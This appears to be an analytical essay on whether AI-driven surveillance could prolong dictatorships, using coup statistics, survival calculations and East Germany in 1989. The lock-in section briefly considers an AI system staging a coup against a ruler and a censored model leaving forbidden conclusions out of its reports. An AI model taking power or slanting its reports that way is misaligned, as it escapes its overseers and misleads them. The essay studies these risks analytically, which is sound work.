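Coup plotters have to talk to one another before they act. Suppose a general must sound out ten colleagues, and the ruler learns of each conversation with probability *m*. The plot stays secret with probability (1 − *m*)^10. If *m* is 5 percent, the plot has a 60 percent chance of staying secret. If *m* is 30 percent, the chance is under 3 percent.

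Watching the elite takes far less labor than watching the public. Assigning a five-person team to each of 2,000 generals, ministers and party bosses would take 10,000 people, about a ninth of the Stasi's staff. A large secret police force could do this without software. Trust is the harder problem, because the ruler's own intelligence chief may be the threat, as in South Korea in 1979. Hanson argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021) that a totalitarian government has to stop people from discussing rebellion, and has to be even stricter with the officials who manage the system. Software that sends its findings directly to the ruler would involve fewer such officials, though he would still have to watch the engineers.

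Closer monitoring could also provoke a coup. In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to replace him. If he could hear all their conversations, they could no longer make that threat, so they have a reason to remove him before the surveillance system is finished. A dictator who gets past this point becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom his inner circle can no longer credibly threaten. Such rulers usually leave power in ways other than a coup by their allies. Saddam Hussein was overthrown by a foreign invasion and Muammar Qaddafi by an uprising, while Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

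A regime does not always last longer when its dictator is more secure. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-based ones. Surveillance that freed China's leader from relying on his colleagues might therefore weaken the Communist Party's hold on power.

Uprisings are difficult to prevent when nobody plans them. In December 1989, the Romanian government called the rally in Bucharest that turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, so a list of protest organizers would not have helped him much. The protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and he was captured within three days.

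Uprisings may also constrain dictators less than many people assume. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought dictators had to follow public opinion or face overthrow. Bryan Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. If so, a dictator gains less by making revolution impossible.

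Surveillance can help a ruler decide whether to negotiate, but other things may matter more, especially what will happen to him after he loses office. Geddes and colleagues find that 69 percent of personalist dictators went into exile, went to prison or died violently after losing office, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. In both kinds of regime, leaders fared much better if a democracy followed. A ruler who learned from private messages how many people hated him might bargain early, while he could still get good terms, or might decide never to leave.

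Surveillance does little against other threats. It may catch a foreign spy or an assassin who has accomplices, but it cannot stop an invading army, replace the troops and loans that a foreign patron withdraws, or keep an old ruler alive. When the ruler dies, the surveillance files help whoever controls them, who may be his chosen heir or the heir's most dangerous rival.

### How many years surveillance could add

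A dictator who faces the same risk *r* of losing power every year lasts 1 / *r* years on average, so an illustrative risk of 5 percent gives 20 years. By Svolik's shares, coups account for 3.4 of those 5 percentage points, uprisings for 0.5, and pressure to democratize, assassination and foreign intervention together for the other 1.1.

| What surveillance achieves | Yearly risk | Expected survival |
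|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 20 years |
| Ends all uprisings | 4.5% | 22 years |
| Halves the risk of coups | 3.3% | 30 years |
| Does both | 2.8% | 36 years |

Ending every uprising adds about two years to a dictatorship, while halving the risk of coups adds ten. On these figures, a dictator gains far more from watching his generals than from watching the public.

The gap between ending uprisings and halving coups is smaller for regimes than for leaders. Suppose half of coups and assassinations leave the regime in place, and all other exits end it. A regime with a 5 percent yearly risk of falling would last 24 years on average if surveillance ended uprisings and 27 if it halved coups.

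For recent dictators, watching the elite no longer has an advantage. If coups cause 10 percent of exits and revolts 12 percent, ending all revolts raises expected survival from 20 years to about 23, and halving coups raises it to 21. Most of the dictators in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's recent data left in other ways, such as civil war, elections, term limits or death. Frantz and colleagues also conclude that mass mobilization has become the most frequent threat to dictatorships.

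But these calculations treat the causes as separate, and they often overlap. Svolik counts Ceaușescu's fall as a popular uprising, yet the army's refusal to shoot helped decide it. A ruler who knew which commanders would refuse could replace them before any crowd formed. Monitoring insiders therefore protects against uprisings as well as coups, and is probably still the most valuable kind of surveillance for a dictator.

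Dictatorships have been lasting longer. Democracy Digest cites a calculation by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since. Digital tools spread during the later period, but the kinds of dictatorship also changed. About 13 percent of military regimes fall each year, and their share of autocracies dropped from 38 percent between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 percent by 2014. If all other regimes fell at 5 percent a year, the decline in military regimes alone would raise expected survival from about 12 years to 17, roughly a third of the increase.

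### The ruler's calculation

Monitoring everyone costs money and can make enemies. A ruler who cares only about keeping power should do it if

(*d* − *b*) × *V* > *c*

where

- *d* is the yearly risk of losing power that monitoring removes
- *b* is the risk it adds by angering people
- *V* is what the ruler would pay to avoid losing power
- *c* is the yearly cost of monitoring and follow-up

Suppose the rulers of the imaginary East Germany would pay $100 billion to avoid losing power. If software that listens to everyone ended all uprisings, it would cut their yearly risk of losing power by about 0.5 percentage points, which would be worth $500 million a year. Human listeners would cost $88 billion, far more than that benefit. The average Chinese model would cost $375 million, so it would be worth buying if follow-up is cheap.

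If false arrests add 0.2 points of risk, the benefit falls to $300 million, and the average Chinese model is no longer worth the price. Monitoring with a model at $0.10 per million tokens would cost $241 million, so it would still be worthwhile. As the cost approaches zero, the ruler gains from monitoring whenever it prevents more unrest than it causes.

By the same calculation, watching the elite is worth the cost even without AI. Assigning a five-person team to each of 2,000 people, at $30,000 a year per watcher, costs $300 million a year, while halving the risk of coups is worth $1.7 billion. A ruler with a force he could trust should therefore have been doing this long before AI. Cheap software makes the biggest difference to whether a ruler watches the public, who have historically been the smaller danger.

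Cheaper surveillance also favors preventive repression. The main disadvantage of acting before protests start is the yearly expense, whereas a government that waits spends little until a crisis. Better information can also let rulers harass or arrest a few people quietly, as Steinert argues the Stasi did, which may keep the backlash small.

Rulers cannot observe how much risk surveillance removes. A quiet year may mean that surveillance worked or that nobody was planning anything, and security chiefs who want larger budgets will prefer the first explanation. So some governments will probably buy more surveillance than the formula justifies.

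### East Germany in 1989

The Stasi knew its organized opponents well. In June 1989 it reported to the party leadership that there were about 160 opposition groups, most of them connected with churches, with around 2,500 active members. Of these members, 600 had leading roles and about 60 formed a "hard core". The Stasi also had lists of people to intern in a crisis. On August 31, Erich Mielke asked his senior officers whether another uprising like that of June 17, 1953, was about to break out. A colonel replied that it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

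In September 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands left that way. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militia, but nobody ordered them to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

On November 9, a member of the Politburo mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately, and crowds went to the border crossings in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the Stasi lieutenant colonel on duty at Bornholmer Strasse, telephoned his superiors several times, got no useful orders and finally let everyone through. In December citizens began occupying Stasi district offices, starting in Erfurt, to stop officers from destroying files. A crowd entered the headquarters in Berlin on January 15, 1990, and the officers, though armed, did not fight.

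Soviet policy is the most important explanation for the East German regime's collapse. Soviet tanks saved the regime in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops in East Germany in their barracks. The Communist parties of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania also lost their monopoly on power within about a year. These losses suggest a shared cause, because the countries' secret police forces differed greatly in size.

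But the loss of a patron does not explain why East Germany's leaders did not use their own forces. China's leaders had crushed the Tiananmen protests that June without foreign help. One difference was that East Germany's leaders thought they needed Western loans, which a massacre would have endangered. In late October, the country's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that it would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 percent the next year just to stop foreign debt from growing. His debt figures later turned out to be too high, but the leaders did not know that.

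The leadership was also in disarray. Erich Honecker, the party leader, was ill for much of the summer, and his colleagues removed him in October. For decades, the party had chosen Stasi officers for their loyalty and trained them to carry out its decisions. This made them unlikely to rebel but left them with little idea what to do when the party stopped making decisions.

Knowing about 2,500 activists was of limited use to the Stasi against 70,000 marchers. In "The Limits of Coercive Surveillance" (2001), the sociologist Steven Pfaff argued that East Germany's surveillance could make people conform outwardly but could not make them committed to the regime. East Germans behaved as the authorities required and kept their real opinions for family and friends. When punishment no longer seemed certain, many had little reason to keep conforming.

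Language models might have warned the Stasi earlier that the marches would be large, and would certainly have given it more names, but they could not have supplied Soviet tanks or paid the country's debt. Automated enforcement might have mattered more. On November 9, a tired officer facing a crowd decided to open a border gate. A gate that opened only on the ministry's command could have stayed shut, though it is hard to know whether that would have saved the regime or only led to deaths at the border.

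### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

Some writers worry about a dictatorship lasting centuries or longer, an outcome they call lock-in. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* observes that war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states. A permanent one would have to avoid falling to any of these.

Caplan argued early for taking this possibility seriously in "The Totalitarian Threat", a book chapter he summarized on Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident. He thinks it depends mainly on succession, because a regime can survive only if later leaders are as committed as its founders.

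Totalitarian states have to expose future leaders to the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but the experience may weaken those leaders' belief in the system. Caplan is therefore especially worried about technology that helps solve the succession problem and about movement toward a world government, which would have no rivals. In a later Econlib post (2008), he guessed that there is a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

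A contributor to a book discussion on Econlib suggests another reason successors tend to be milder. A ruthless founder eliminates everyone nearly as ruthless, so only gentler people are left to follow him. North Korea may have avoided this by passing power within one family. Another participant, Alcorn, doubts that inheritance reliably produces rulers who use brutality effectively.

Surveillance could help a founder check whether his heirs still share his beliefs. He would learn more from recordings of a candidate's conversations since childhood than from a loyalty interview. But a candidate who knew about the recordings would learn to sound loyal, and people can lose their convictions after they take office.

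A dictatorship that lasts longer is also still far from permanent. With a 5 percent risk of falling each year, it has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. If surveillance ended uprisings and halved coups, that chance would rise to about 6 percent. A regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent to have even odds of lasting a thousand years. In the example, the risk from foreign intervention alone is nearly four times as high, which supports Caplan's view that rival states are an important safeguard.

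In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how much more advanced AI could make permanence possible. They have in mind AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of a ruler's or an institution's goals without loss, because copies can correct one another's errors.
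2. If developers learn to build AI that reliably pursues a given goal, such systems could enforce those goals without growing old or losing faith.
3. Many systems could check one another, and older copies could replace any that had drifted.
4. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could interrupt it.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years or longer. Their scenario would remove most of the usual threats, because AI would replace the officials who stage coups and the soldiers who refuse to shoot, and succession would no longer matter.

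The conclusion depends mainly on the ruler having reliably loyal AI and worldwide dominance, and cheap surveillance provides neither. If developers cannot verify what an AI system is trying to do, a ruler who gives it control of his army may be exposing himself to a coup by that system. As long as several powerful states remain, each can still defeat or subvert the others. Surveillance could still matter if it kept a ruler in power for even a few more decades while he tried to meet these conditions.

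### What frightened people hide from rulers

The main argument against lock-in is that dictators make mistakes because they do not know what their subjects think. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has to punish disloyalty, the more reason people have to pretend to be loyal, and the less he can trust their support.

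Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification explains why the resulting collapse can surprise everybody. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person protests alone, the second joins, and soon all 100 are in the street. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the protest would stop at one person. A slight change in one person's willingness to protest can therefore be enough to prevent a revolution.

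The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that communist regimes partly solved the problem of detecting discontent. Secret police uncovered hidden opposition, while citizens voluntarily wrote to the authorities about bad housing or missing goods. From these complaints, the regime learned about problems before they turned into opposition, but people wrote only while they expected help. In communist Bulgaria, complaints fell in the late 1980s as people lost that expectation. Software can sort millions of such letters cheaply, but people still have to be willing to write them.

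Governments can also learn from criticism they leave uncensored. Frantz and colleagues cite Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, who report that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption so that the government can monitor local officials.

Reading private speech could at first offer a way around the dilemma, because people who praise the government at work may complain about it to a sister. Software can now read millions of such conversations, which could give a ruler a far better picture of public opinion than the Stasi's reports gave Honecker. But if the ruler also uses these conversations to find offenders, people will start to watch what they say at home, and private speech will gradually become a less accurate measure of opinion.

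The ruler would also struggle to check the software's results. In a democracy, an election eventually shows whether the polls were right, but a dictatorship has no comparable test. A model trained on censored text may repeat the censors' picture of a contented public. If its developers have also taught it to avoid forbidden conclusions, its reports may omit those conclusions, as a nervous official's would.

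Accurate information does not help a ruler who rejects it. The Stasi reported discontent over shortages and travel restrictions, but Honecker said after his fall that he had given its reports little weight because they resembled what the Western press was writing. Glaeser (2011), in *Political Epistemics*, traces part of the failure to Stasi officers' belief that socialism served everyone's interests. They therefore tended to explain opposition as the work of Western enemies and had trouble understanding dissidents who wanted to reform socialism. An LLM instructed to interpret opposition the same way would probably also attribute much of it to Western agents.

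A misinformed regime can still last for decades. East Germany lasted 40 years, and North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s. Bad information makes serious mistakes likely, but a regime can survive many of them if its army stays loyal and no foreign power intervenes.

Kuran's thresholds also limit what better information could achieve. Even software that measured everyone's opinions accurately could not reliably predict a protest that depended on whether one person needed one companion or two to join. But it could detect the first protester within minutes. If the police arrived before anyone else had joined, the other 99 people would never find out how many of them were willing to join.
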